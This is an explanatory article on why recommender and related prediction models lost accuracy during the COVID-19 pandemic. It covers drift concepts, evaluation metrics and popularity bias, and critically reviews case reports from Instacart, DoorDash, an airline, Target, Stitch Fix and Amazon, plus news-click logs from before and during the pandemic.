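# How recommender systems lose accuracy under external shocks such as the COVID-19 pandemic

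## How recommenders learn from past behaviour and why a sudden change can break them

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for a particular person at a particular moment from a catalogue too large to browse. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, video services to suggest films, and news sites to suggest articles. Most recommenders work from records of what people did before, so they depend on next week's behaviour being roughly like last month's, which it usually is. An external shock, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, is an event outside the platform that breaks this pattern by changing, within days or weeks, what users do or what suppliers can deliver. A model is stale if it keeps serving recommendations after the shock but was trained only on data from before it. How badly a stale model performs depends largely on what it stored about the past.

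### From clicks to a ranked list

*Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) describes recommendation as a scoring task. A function takes a context and an item and returns a score, and the system sorts the catalogue by score and shows the top few items. The context may be just the user, or it may also include the time, the product on the screen, or the last items the user picked.

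Recommenders usually learn from implicit feedback, such as clicks, views and purchases, rather than from star ratings that people give deliberately. Implicit feedback is plentiful, but it is weak evidence of what people like. A purchase is some evidence that the buyer liked the product, but a missing purchase shows very little, because the items a user never touched include both those she has no interest in and those the system should show her next. Training still has to treat all of these items as weak negatives, because the log contains no other negative examples.

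Collaborative filtering uses these records to make personal suggestions, assuming that people who behaved alike will continue to like similar things. The model gives every user and every item a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. It scores an item for a user by taking the inner product of their vectors, which means multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. A user at (2, 1) and an item at (3, 0) score 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6. An item at (0, 4) scores 4 for the same user, so it ranks lower. The coordinates have no assigned meaning. Matrix factorisation, the simplest model of this kind, learns one vector per user and one per item directly. LightGCN, a graph-based model common in the research, first mixes each vector with those of its neighbours in the network linking users to the items they interacted with, then takes the same inner product.

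Training adjusts the vectors until the scores fit the log. One common rule, BPR, takes an item i that user u chose and an item j that she did not, and computes the loss −ln σ(s(u,i) − s(u,j)), where s is the score and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen item scores well above the other one, and each training step moves the vectors a little in the direction that reduces it. Another rule, the softmax loss, makes the probability of choosing an item proportional to exp(score) and adjusts the vectors to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Under either rule, the item vectors stay fixed until the next training run, so they do not reflect sales made since the last one.

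### Scoring the ranking

To test a model, researchers withhold some interactions, have the model rank items for the user concerned, and record the withheld item's rank, r. Which interactions they withhold, and from what dates, matters a great deal when they are studying a shock. *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, by Krichene and Rendle, gives one-line formulas for the usual scores when only one of n items is right. These scores include mean reciprocal rank (MRR), normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) and area under the curve (AUC), and an evaluation averages them over all test cases.

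| Score | Value for one test case | Right item 3rd of 1,000, k = 10 | Right item 30th of 1,000, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@k | 1 if r ≤ k, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MRR@k | 1/r if r ≤ k, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| NDCG@k | 1/log₂(r + 1) if r ≤ k, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| AUC | (n − r)/(n − 1) | 0.998 | 0.971 |

Hit@k measures only whether the right item is in the top k. *Not All Is Lost* (2026), a paper on repairing user representations, notes that it equals recall@k when each test case has one right item, so the two names often refer to the same number. MRR and NDCG also give more credit when the right item ranks higher. First place counts for twice as much as second under MRR, and 1.58 times as much under NDCG. AUC is the probability that a random right item scores above a random wrong one, and chance level is 0.5. Engineers also use it for models that output a yes or no, such as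 click predictors.

Unlike the other accuracy metrics, AUC falls linearly as the right item moves down the ranking, so moving an item from place 101 to place 100 raises AUC as much as moving it from second to first. Krichene and Rendle compare two invented recommenders on a pool of 10,000 items. The first ranks the right item 100th in all five test cases, which gives an AUC of 0.990 but no hits in the top ten. The second ranks it 212th, 2nd, 743rd, 5,342nd and 1,548th, which gives an AUC of only 0.843 but one hit in five cases. A shopper would probably prefer the second. A drop of a few points in AUC during the pandemic is therefore not equivalent to a drop of a few points in Hit@10.

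The size of the candidate pool also affects the scores. Many studies save computing time by ranking the right item against a random sample of others. When Krichene and Rendle sampled 99 other items, the recall@10 of a recommender that always ranked the right item 100th among all items rose from 0 to 1. *Not All Is Lost* ranks the right item among 500 candidates. Scores from pools of different sizes are not comparable, and in general neither are the percentage drops computed from them.

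### What can shift

A recommender predicts an outcome Y from inputs X. X might include a user, an item and any other data the model takes in, while Y might be whether the user picks the item. The joint distribution factors into P(X) · P(Y|X). The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) explains that a change can therefore affect the inputs, the relation between inputs and outcome, or both. Covariate shift is a change in P(X), as when many more sessions come from first-time users but people with the same inputs behave as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X), where the same inputs now go with a different outcome.

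The vocabulary is inconsistent. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives "virtual concept drift" as another name for covariate shift. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), some writers reserve "concept drift" for slow change and call a sudden change "concept shift". Some company papers use "concept drift" for any kind of drift, so "our model suffered from concept drift in March 2020" may mean only that the data changed.

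Drift also varies in speed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* defines abrupt drift as an instantaneous change in the process that generates the data, and gradual drift as a period in which the old and new processes each produce part of the data. A pandemic can cause both, since a lockdown starts on a set date but people change their habits at their own pace. Drift seems milder in ordinary weeks. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) examined how features changed over time in a large production recommender and found that they all fluctuated, but that for most items and users the fluctuations were bounded and accumulated little from day to day. These bounds still allow large swings, since for most items the standard deviation of the three-day click rate was below four times its mean. Even so, methods built around this kind of drift assume that the data stay within a limited range, and that assumption fails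 in a shock.

The shift most specific to recommenders is a change in popularity. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Collaborative Filtering to Popularity Distribution Shift*, define it as a difference between the training and test data in how the number of interactions per item (or per user) is distributed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Collaborative Filtering to Popularity Distribution Shift*, give two everyday examples, the change of seasons and the difference between weekday and weekend sales of takeaway food. They also distinguish popularity shift from the better-known popularity bias. Work on bias, they argue, tends to assume that the popularity pattern of the test data is known or can be guessed in advance, but nobody has that knowledge before a shock.

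Definitions based on counts should include how interactions are spread over particular items, not just the overall shape of the distribution. If two products swap places, the distribution keeps the same shape (a few bestsellers, a long tail), so a histogram of the counts doesn't change. But the ranking that a model learned from the old counts is now wrong.

### How popularity gets into the vectors

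Popularity appears nowhere in the inner product, and yet trained vectors carry it very reliably. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, derive the reason from BPR. Each time a user picks an item, the training step pulls the item's vector towards the user's. Adding up the pulls on item i gives a total proportional to

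Pop(i) × (average vector of the users who picked i),

where Pop(i) is the number of those users. An item with a handful of buyers gets a weak pull in some direction of its own. A bestseller gets a strong pull, and because its buyers are so many and so mixed, their average comes close to the average of all users. The bestsellers thus all move the same way, and the better they sell, the further they go. A typical user's vector then has a large inner product with anything that lies in that direction, whatever her own taste.

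To check this, Liu and colleagues trained LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings. They drew a line from the centre of the least popular items to the centre of the most popular and measured each item's position along it. Position had a correlation of 0.99 with popularity. This is partly because they chose the ends of the line by popularity, though that choice does not force the items in between into such good order. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, found much the same without such a line. They used singular value decomposition to break the full table of a model's predicted scores for every user and item into independent patterns, ordered by strength. For three models on three datasets, the strongest pattern across items had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the items' interaction counts, where 1 means the same direction.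 *Test Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023) reports that the length of the vectors also correlated positively with popularity, for every dataset and training loss in the study.

Models also over-recommend items that are already popular. In a Douban dataset that Lin and colleagues examined, the most popular 20% of items drew 86.3% of all interactions, but matrix factorisation gave them over 99.7% of the recommendation slots, and gave the top 0.6% more than 63%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to two features of the method. Short vectors can hold only a few patterns, which gives the strongest one more weight, and gradient training learns the strongest pattern first and leaves the finer ones only partly learned. If a shock moves demand away from those bestsellers, a model that hasn't been updated may still give them nearly all of its slots.

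While popularity is stable, none of this hurts accuracy much, because what sold well last week will probably sell well this week. Zhang, Ma and colleagues call popularity a shortcut because a model can reach a low training loss more easily by using it than by learning what each person likes. They describe the failure as a change between the training and test periods in P(y | d_u, d_i), the probability of an interaction given the popularity of the user (d_u) and the item (d_i). The vector still contains the old popularity count, which no longer predicts the next purchase.

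Zhang, Zheng and colleagues divide every learned representation into two parts: preference, which reflects a user's interest in an item's properties and which they assume is stable, and popularity, which comes from conformity and changes over time. Training methods that try to keep only the preference part depend on this division. It seems reasonable for seasons and fashions, but I would not rely on it for a pandemic. Someone buying her first box of masks is hardly following a fashion, and her earlier purchases would not have shown a stable taste that predicted this one. Because the need is new, a model that separated preference from popularity perfectly could miss her purchase just as badly as one that didn't.

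### A shop with two products

In this example with invented numbers, a shop sells phone cases and face masks. Every customer has the same affinity for both, so the preference part of the score cancels out and only popularity remains. The score is the natural logarithm of weekly sales because, under the softmax loss that Rendle describes, purchase probability is proportional to exp(score). A score of ln(sales) therefore reproduces each product's share of sales exactly, which is the best a model can do if it cannot tell customers apart.

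| | Phone cases: sales (score) | Masks: sales (score) | Top suggestion | Purchases it matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 900 (6.80) | 10 (2.30) | cases | 99% |
| After, stale model | 300 (6.80) | 3,000 (2.30) | cases | 9% |
| After, retrained model | 300 (5.70) | 3,000 (8.01) | masks | 91% |

The stale model still ranks cases first, with scores of 6.80 for cases and 2.30 for masks, while ten times as many people buy masks. Its arithmetic is still correct, but it uses an old count.

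Personal taste offers only limited protection against stale scores. The stale score for cases is 4.5 points higher than the one for masks. If the shop let affinities differ between customers, a customer's affinity for masks would have to be 4.5 points higher than her affinity for cases before masks reached the top of her list. Because the scores are logarithms, that is a preference of 90 to 1.

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the metric. Hit@1, the share of purchases that match the top suggestion, falls by 90 percentage points. Because masks still come second on a list of two, mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on the same data falls only from 0.99 to 0.55, and Hit@2 does not change.

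Whether the shift counts as covariate shift or concept drift depends on how the shop built its model. If the model had taken current weekly sales as an input, the rule "score equals the logarithm of current sales" would have held through the shock. This would be covariate shift, because only the inputs changed. The stale model instead has the old sales figure built into its item vectors, so the same customer and product now go with a different outcome, which is concept drift.

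### Other routes to failure

Recommenders can also fail on products with no past interactions, either because the products did not exist before the shock or because nobody bought them. A pure collaborative filter has no basis for placing such a product's vector. Systems that match text can use a new product's title, but they can also become less accurate on unfamiliar goods. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Text-Matching Recommendation Systems*, Bansal, Sharma and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a general language model on Amazon product titles, leaving out queries from five product categories. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct top suggestions from 20.0% to 38.7% on familiar categories but lowered it from 30.6% to 28.3% on the missing ones. The fine-tuned model relied on word fragments that happened to work in training. It gave so much weight to "rowe", from the appliance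 brand Rowenta, that it matched a spoke wrench by a firm called Rowe to Rowenta products. Because Bansal and colleagues created the gap by deleting categories rather than studying a real event, their results show that extra training on past behaviour can reduce accuracy on new goods but are little help in estimating how much a pandemic would reduce it.

The purpose behind a click may change while the click looks the same. Before a lockdown, someone who looks at desk chairs may be fitting out an office, so more chairs are a sensible suggestion. Once the lockdown starts, she may be setting up a corner of the bedroom, and a lamp or a headset would be more useful. This is concept drift in the strict sense. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that user intent can change over time, but for simplicity they hold the relevance of one item to another fixed in their analysis. Even under that assumption,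 their models failed on new categories.

Stock shortages cause a subtler problem. When an item sells out, the system can no longer usefully recommend it, and new purchases of it stop appearing in the log, where a sold-out product looks just like an unwanted one. If 3,000 customers of the invented shop want masks but only 200 boxes arrive, the log shows 300 cases and 200 masks. A model retrained on that log reflects the supply of masks rather than the demand for them. It scores cases at 5.70 and masks at 5.30, and keeps putting cases first even when a large delivery of masks arrives.

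The recommender's own output also affects the data it learns from. Users mostly choose among the items they are shown, so the gaps in the data are not random. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) calls this problem exposure shift. Lin and colleagues mention that the loop between user and system worsens popularity bias over time. After a shock, the loop can also slow recovery, because new data is not always good data. A stale model that keeps showing cases collects clicks on cases, and the next training run treats those clicks as evidence of demand. The strength of this effect depends on how many people find masks another way, such as through the search box.

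### Three meanings of "collapse"

A report that a recommender "collapsed" in the spring of 2020 can mean three different things, and two of them happened in the invented shop. Its match rate fell from 99% to 9%, and retraining raised it only to 91%. Purchases had become more evenly divided between the two products, so suggesting the same product to everybody could match at most 3,000 of the 3,300 purchases. Of the 90 points lost, about 82 came from staleness and 8 from behaviour that had become harder to predict for any model with the same information.

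Attributing a real drop in accuracy to a stale model requires comparing it with a freshly trained one on the same later period, because a lower score after the shock could also mean that behaviour became less predictable. To check for that, it helps to track the score of a rule with nothing to train, such as "suggest whatever the user picked last". Such a rule cannot go stale, so its score changes only when behaviour does. Behaviour can also become easier to predict. If the shop had sold 30,000 masks and 300 cases, a retrained model would have been right 99% of the time and the stale one 1%. In that case, comparing a regularly retrained system's scores before and after the shock would show no damage.

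*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents DISDE, a method that gives a finer breakdown of a model's drop in performance under shift. It attributes the drop to three terms: a larger share of cases that were familiar from training but hard to predict, a changed relation between inputs and outcome, and poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training. This helps in deciding what to fix, but it does not quite answer the question about behaviour, because which cases count as "hard" depends on the model being examined, and a different model might predict the same cases well.

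The remaining meaning of "collapse" is a failure in a different model from the one that ranks products. A working recommender usually combines several models. Rendle describes systems in which one model retrieves candidates from the catalogue and a second reorders them, and a shop will often have others, for example to predict whether an item is in stock. Each has its own training data and can become outdated separately. Several of the best-known accuracy figures from the pandemic come from these supporting models, including stock predictors, and measure how often the model predicted availability correctly, not how well products were ranked for a customer. For example, a ranker might correctly put masks first while a stock predictor trained on weeks of normal demand marks them as available in a shop that has sold out. The customer then can't buy masks, and retraining the ranker would not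 fix the stock prediction.

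## What companies reported when the pandemic began

Instacart, a North American service that delivers groceries from other companies' stores, relies on a stock predictor of this kind. A customer orders in an app, and a paid shopper collects the goods from the store. Because Instacart cannot see the shelves, the model estimates how likely a shopper is to find a given product in a given store. Shoppers supply the training data by marking items as found or not found.

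Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that, from mid-March, a metric Instacart used to evaluate this availability model fell from 93% to 61%. By 9 June, when the article appeared, it was about 85%. Customers who used to buy toilet paper now and then had emptied the stores of it, and had also stockpiled wipes, hand sanitiser, eggs and cheese. Vanian's sources were Instacart's machine learning director, Sharath Rao, and a graph from the company.

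The availability model's score affects what the customer sees, even though the model does not rank products by taste. When the score is low, the app suggests choosing a replacement. In Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*, an interview from the spring of 2020, the company's chief technology officer, Mark Schaaf, added that the app could now remove out-of-stock items from search results. He said this was why people searching for baking yeast in early April might not have seen any. The app may therefore let customers order flour that is out of stock if the score is too high, or hide flour that is available if it is too low.

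### What fell from 93% to 61%

The figures of 93% before the pandemic and 61% after it began may not measure how often the model was right. In one place, Vanian writes that the metric was correct about 85% of the time in June, but elsewhere he describes it as a measure of how many items shoppers find at a store. In Progressive Grocer's *Instacart Has Algorithms for Avocados*, Schaaf called the latter the "found rate", meaning how often an item is on the shelf where it is supposed to be. His numbers are so close to Vanian's that they were probably describing the same metric, though neither source confirms it.

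| | Vanian | Instacart | Progressive Grocer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 93% to 61%, from mid-March | nearly 30% fewer ordered items found, early March | above 90% to 60%, late March |
| Recovery | about 85% in June | no figure | above 90%, date not given |
| Data used | several weeks, cut to at most ten days | 30 days, cut to one week or even three days | no figure |
| Scoring | every three hours, then hourly | rate doubled, to hourly | no figure |

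A found rate can fall sharply even when the model's forecasts are perfect. Suppose customers order 100 items, the model gives each a 60% chance of being on the shelf, and shoppers find 60. The found rate is 60%, exactly as forecast. If the model had given each item a 95% chance, the found rate would still be 60%, but the forecast would have been 35 percentage points too high.

The found rate can also recover without any improvement in the model. Suppose 50 orders are for items with a 90% chance of being found and 50 are for items with a 30% chance. Shoppers find 45 of the first group and 15 of the second, a found rate of 60%. If the app stops offering the second group, the found rate rises to 90%.

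The drop from 93% to 61% therefore probably combines empty shelves with model error, in unknown proportions. In *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic* (2023), Instacart acknowledged that its model at the time struggled to keep pace, which widened the gap between predicted availability and what shoppers found, but it did not say by how much.

### From a shorter memory to a longer one

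Rao described the fix to Vanian as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness. His team trained the model on at most ten days of records, scored the catalogue every hour, and retuned the model's settings. The short window was tested again in the week before Vanian's article appeared, when protests over the killing of George Floyd by Minneapolis police changed what people bought, which stores opened, and how well stocked they were.

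Instacart's later account suggests that a shorter window was not enough. Models respond slowly to an abrupt change because they first need to collect enough observations, and the company found it hard to retrain them during a crisis. It turned to adjusting the threshold score below which the app treats an item as unavailable, which was quicker. A higher threshold raises the found rate, so fewer customers are disappointed, but it gives them less choice by hiding more products, including some that are in stock. Changing the threshold does not make the model more accurate, but it limits the harm while the model catches up.

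By 2023 Instacart had also replaced the model itself. In *How Instacart Modernized the Prediction of Real Time Availability*, Instacart describes a design with three parts:

- A general score estimates how often shoppers normally find the item, from 7 to 180 days of records. For organic bananas, a week of data from one store may be enough, while a rarely bought product may need half a year of purchases from the whole country.
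- A trending score estimates how far the item has recently departed from that norm, using the past half day to 30 days.
- A real-time score starts from the latest report from the store. If a shopper has just found the shelf empty, it uses past restocking times to estimate when the item will be back.

The new model combines data from a much shorter period and a much longer one than the model Instacart used in 2019. The long record gives it a stable starting point, which the recent data correct. Only about 1% of items have recent enough reports for the real-time part, so the rest depend on the slower scores. Instacart reports that computing costs fell by about 80% and that the new model did better in offline tests and live experiments, but it gives no accuracy figures.

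### Smaller shocks after 2020

The same posts also describe later shocks. Instacart says that floods in New York and shortages of baby formula and tampons each caused a smaller version of the same problem, with a spike in orders cancelled because items were out of stock. It says the trending score should also pick up water shortages after a snowstorm or hurricane.

The baby formula shortage is the best-described example. In *Instacart's Item Availability Architecture*, Prescott explains that the found rate for formula dropped significantly and that his team responded by changing the threshold for that category alone. A separate threshold for every combination of three models on trial, three product categories, four retailers, two regions and eight user groups would require 576 thresholds. Instacart instead set one base threshold for each model and added or subtracted a fixed amount for each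 affected segment, so an engineer could adjust the threshold for formula without changing any others.

A shock to one category is easy to miss in a company-wide average. If formula made up 1% of orders and its found rate fell from 90% to 50%, the overall rate would drop by only 0.4 points. Prescott does not say how far formula's found rate fell or how wrong the model was about it. He claims that order quality has returned to its pre-COVID level, and supports this with a chart scaled to show the trend without the underlying percentages.

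### DoorDash and the value of old data

DoorDash, which delivers restaurant meals, repaired its model in nearly the opposite way. The model forecasts orders for each region and half-hour, and the company uses the forecasts to decide how many drivers it needs and when to offer them extra pay. Because the model does not choose which restaurants a customer sees, its problems are only indirect evidence about recommenders.

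Cai, who had been an engineering intern at the company that summer, described the work in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (September 2020). The old model had learned that people tend to eat out between March and May, so it severely underpredicted demand when restrictions began and people ordered in instead. Its performance partly recovered before anyone rebuilt it.

Cai's metric is the share of slots in which the forecast exceeded actual demand, with busy slots counting for more. DoorDash wants this share to stay within a target range because having too many drivers leaves some idle, while having too few makes food late. In a three-week test, the old model was in range 67% of the time and the rebuilt one 95%. Cai gives no figure from before the pandemic, so the 28-point gap measures the new model's advantage over the old one, not how far the old one had fallen.

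Like Rao, Cai expected old data to be harmful, and tried training on fewer records from before the pandemic, then on fewer from its chaotic first weeks. These changes made little difference or made the forecasts worse, while extending the training data from eight weeks to a full year improved them significantly. Cai also aimed the model at the middle of the target range instead of the top, and replaced raw timestamps with the day of the week and how close the time was to a mealtime. Some of these changes would probably have helped in an ordinary year too.

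The two companies' results are compatible given what each model had to predict. DoorDash's inputs include the demand of recent days, which already reflects the jump in orders. The model can then use a year of history to learn how demand varies within a week or around a holiday, and much of that still holds after the jump. It resembles the version of the invented shop that takes current sales as an input. In a panic, the stock of hand sanitiser on a shelf follows no such stable pattern, and a record from three weeks ago is little help in predicting whether any is left. Neither company tested this explanation, though Cai found that removing some of the past-demand inputs made the forecasts worse, which is consistent with it.

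### An airline classifier that fell to chance

The model that failed most completely came from an international airline. In *Distribution Shift in Airline Customer Behavior during COVID-19*, Garg, Shukla and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier that predicted whether a customer would buy an optional extra with a ticket. The airline used these predictions to price the extra, not to rank products, so this too is a supporting model. It is more similar to a recommender than a driver forecast is, because click and purchase predictors inside recommenders estimate the same kind of probability.

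The team trained the classifier on data from March to December 2019 and tracked its AUC from January 2020 to April 2021. AUC fell from 75% in training to 50% in testing, which is chance level. A general fall in sales could not alone have caused this drop, because AUC measures how well the classifier ranks buyers above non-buyers. If every customer had become half as likely to buy, the ranking would still have been right and AUC would have barely changed.

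Garg and colleagues had checked the model beforehand with K-fold cross-validation and found no problem. This procedure divides the data into K parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. It is good at detecting a model that has memorised individual customers. But all the parts came from the same months of 2019, so every test set resembled its training set, and a model that relied on the habits of 2019 would pass every test.

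Passengers began booking closer to departure, travelling alone more often, and buying more one-way tickets, while the airline moved to shorter routes. Using two drift detectors, the team found changes in the mix of bookings (covariate shift) and in how likely a given booking was to lead to a purchase (concept drift).

Garg and colleagues did not train a second classifier on the pandemic months, so it is unclear how much of the 25-point drop came from the model being out of date and how much from behaviour becoming less predictable. Some of the drop may not be due to the pandemic, since models usually score somewhat better in training than on later data. They suggest fixes, such as giving more weight to the shifted cases or training a separate model for each new pattern, but left testing them for later. Deepair, the company where Shukla works, funded the research.

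### Recommenders at Target and Stitch Fix

Two of the documented cases concern systems that suggest products. *Personalized Category Frequency prediction for Buy It Again recommendations* (Pande, Ghosh and Park, 2023) describes a list that the American retailer Target shows its customers of things they have bought before and may be running out of. One model predicts which categories a customer will buy from again, and another ranks the items within each category.

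As the pandemic brought more people to the app and website, customers shopped online more often. Early feedback then showed that the list was not updating, particularly for the most engaged shoppers. Pande and colleagues suspected that the training labels were the cause. The category model learned from one week of purchases at a time and counted every category a customer bought from that week as a positive case. This described a single trip for someone who shopped once a week, but it combined several trips for someone who ordered every other day, so the model could not learn what that customer needed on a given day.

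They tried scoring the model daily against a single day of purchases and tried training it only on the most engaged customers, those who had bought from more than 25 categories.

| NDCG measured on | Trained on everyone, 7-day test | Trained on everyone, 1-day test | Trained on the most engaged, 1-day test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 0.2325 | 0.3583 | 0.3589 |
| Most engaged customers | 0.2009 | 0.3501 | 0.3602 |

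The scores of 0.2325 and 0.3583 for all customers come from different tasks. The first is for predicting what people will buy tomorrow, and the second is for predicting what they will buy in the next seven days, which has a different set of right answers. Pande and colleagues present the 54% rise as a significant improvement, but it is not a measure of how much the list improved, and the lower score is not a measured pandemic loss. The two one-day columns are comparable, and the gains there are small. Training only on the most engaged customers raised their own NDCG by about 3% and hardly changed the score for everyone else.

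Target's model also had plenty of recent data, unlike the invented shop's. The example training period in the paper runs from January 2021 to July 2022, well into the pandemic. But the weekly rhythm of the model's labels no longer fitted how customers shopped. Pande and colleagues even designed one of its inputs around the weekly trip that many grocery customers make. Regular retraining would not have corrected this, because each new model would have learned from the same weekly labels.

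The other case is Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer whose algorithms recommend clothes to human stylists, who then decide what to send. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) reports what Tatsiana Maskalevich, the company's director of data science, said at a public discussion that September. Sales of yoga pants, leggings and similar clothes had risen by 350% in the previous quarter as customers worked from home. The algorithms had not yet adjusted, so the stylists had to do more of the guessing about what people wanted.

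Maskalevich gave no accuracy figure. Even a simple measure, such as the number of items customers kept, would have been hard to interpret because it would have reflected the stylists' corrections as well as the algorithms' mistakes. The stylists may also have helped the system recover. If a stylist sent leggings instead of a suggested blazer and the customer kept them, Stitch Fix would have gained a record of that preference, which a fully automatic recommender that kept suggesting blazers would not have produced.

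### Amazon's buy box and a much-repeated article

Much of what people believe about recommenders in 2020 goes back to one article, *Our Weird Behavior During the Pandemic is Messing with AI Models* (Heaven, 2020), which MIT Technology Review published on 11 May. Its account of Amazon comes from Rael Cline, the head of Nozzle, a London consultancy that helps Amazon sellers with advertising. Nozzle tracked the top searches on Amazon in several countries. At the end of February, phone cases, phone chargers and Lego dropped out of the top ten in less than a week. By mid-April, all of the top ten searches on the American site were for toilet paper, paper towels, masks, hand sanitiser or disinfectant.

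This is evidence that demand moved between products within days, but it does not show how well Amazon's recommender performed. Amazon's algorithms usually favour sellers who keep their stock in its warehouses. Heaven reports Cline's claim that Amazon had reversed this preference to take pressure off the warehouses, and that the algorithms now seemed more likely to promote sellers who delivered their own goods. If Cline was right, people at Amazon changed the ranking deliberately in response to the shock, which is not evidence that the recommender lost accuracy.

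Multichannel Merchant's *Amazon Adjusted Buy Box Algorithm, Rewarding Merchant Fulfilled Orders* cites other sources to support the claim that Amazon changed its buy box algorithm to favor orders shipped by merchants. The buy box algorithm decides which seller's offer gets the main purchase button when several sell the same product. James Thomson, a former Amazon employee who advises sellers, and a seller of phone accessories had both noticed the change. The magazine could not reach Amazon for comment.

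The seller said that before the change, his conversion rate fell by 50% to 75% when his warehouse stock ran out and his own-delivery offer took over the button, because shoppers easily found a competitor with two-day delivery. After the change, it fell by only 10% to 20%. He guessed that this was because competing offers now took three weeks to arrive. If he was right, the drop would have been smaller under the old algorithm too.

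One remark by Thomson does point to an outdated ranking rule. He thought the algorithm gave delivery time too little weight once delivery times began to vary wildly. That would make sense if Amazon had set the weight when nearly everything arrived in two days, since a factor that barely varies needs little weight. But Thomson was inferring this from outside Amazon, and no measurement supports it.

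Heaven's article also includes one sentence about failing recommendations. Rajeev Sharma of Pactera Edge, an AI consultancy, told Heaven that a large streaming firm was having problems with its recommendation algorithms after a sudden influx of subscribers. He did not name the firm or describe the problems. A week later, a World Economic Forum article (2020) cited the magazine when it stated that systems for recommending online content were among those no longer working as they should. That statement seems to be based only on Sharma's remark about one company.

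### Why the reports cannot be averaged

The people who gave these accounts had something to gain from them. Cai's post appeared on DoorDash's careers site, and Instacart's interview with Schaaf ends with an invitation to apply for a job. An engineering team has more to gain from describing a crisis it solved than from describing one it failed to solve or saying that none occurred. Consultants who maintain AI systems benefit when people believe such systems need constant care. Sharma called AI a living, breathing engine in May, and an Accenture executive used almost the same words at the September event where Maskalevich spoke.

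Featurespace, which sells software for detecting card fraud, was the one company Heaven found that reported little effect on its models. It explained that customers were doing less of what they used to do instead of something new. Its engineers had to adjust only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. Featurespace has a motive to sound reliable, but its explanation is plausible. It suggests that a large change in behaviour does little harm if people still act within the range a model was trained on.

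Selecting the worst cases to report exaggerates the typical loss. If a company has 100 models whose accuracy varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 2 points, the worst of them will be about 5 points below its average in an ordinary week. An engineer who writes about that one will seem to have found a shock. Chance cannot explain a drop of 25 or 32 points, so something clearly happened at the airline and at Instacart, but these two cases are weak evidence of how the average model fared.

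The lack of a control is a more serious problem, because so much changed at once. Instacart's order volume rose to about six times its level a year earlier, and the company brought in hundreds of thousands of new shoppers. A beginner may well miss an item that an experienced shopper would find, which would lower the found rate even with full shelves and a perfect model. Stores also limited how much of certain items each customer could buy. It is just as hard to tell what caused the recovery. While Rao's team shortened the training window, shops were restocking, panic buying was easing, and the app was hiding more of the items it predicted were missing. Any of these could have raised the metric from 61% to 85%.

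DoorDash came closest to a controlled comparison by running its old and new models over the same three weeks. But the models differed in their training data, settings and inputs. Cai also did not repeat the comparison on three weeks from a calm year, so it is unclear how much of the gap would have existed without the pandemic.

None of these companies published ranking scores for the same recommender from before and after March 2020. They also didn't publish a comparison of a model trained before the pandemic with a newly trained one on the same purchases, which would have required little more than a saved copy of the February model.

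## What reader logs from before and during the pandemic show

At least one recommender scored better during the pandemic than before it. In *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation*, Kolb, Nalis and colleagues (2022) trained a model on click logs from the Austrian newspaper DER STANDARD, using one week from before the pandemic and one from each of the first three waves. Accuracy was higher in all three pandemic weeks than in the week before the pandemic. The companies never published such a comparison of ranking scores, but an important difference from their reports is that this study trained a new model for each week.

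Kolb and colleagues used BERT4Rec, a model trained to predict hidden articles in a reader's sequence of clicks from the articles around them. It makes recommendations by predicting the next article. For each wave, they chose the week before cases peaked, and their baseline was the week exactly a year before the second-wave week. They kept only readers with more than five clicks and cut long sessions to the latest 50 clicks. They used 80% of each week's data for training, 10% for validation (which determined when training stopped) and 10% for testing.

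| | 7–13 Nov 2019, before | 22–28 Mar 2020, first wave | 7–13 Nov 2020, second wave | 26 Mar–1 Apr 2021, third wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRR@10 | 0.168 | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| Hit@10 | 0.277 | 0.374 | 0.379 | 0.382 |
| Topic similarity within lists | 0.006 | 0.080 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| All clicks on articles | 13.7 million | 54.7 million | 36.4 million | 26.1 million |
| Share of all clicks on COVID articles | about 0% | 91% | 44% | 51% |
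| Sessions in the model's data | 1.16 million | 1.85 million | 1.97 million | 1.61 million |
| Clicks per session | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Different articles clicked | 50,132 | 41,607 | 50,663 | 44,246 |
| Clicks per article | 173 | 290 | 277 | 266 |

Before the pandemic, the reader's next article was in the model's top ten 28% of the time. This rose to 37% in the first wave and stayed there. The next article also ranked higher within the top ten. When it made the list, its average reciprocal rank (MRR@10 divided by Hit@10) rose from 0.61 before the pandemic to 0.65 in the first wave and 0.67 in the third.

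### Why crowded reading is easier to predict

In the first wave, the number of sessions rose by 59% while the number of different articles that readers opened fell by 17%. Kolb and colleagues interpret this as readers clustering around fewer items, and this clustering is the most likely reason for the better scores. If a site shows everybody its ten most-read articles, its Hit@10 is those articles' share of all clicks. If they draw 15% of clicks in a quiet week and 30% in a crisis, Hit@10 doubles even though the recommendations are no better tailored to individual readers.

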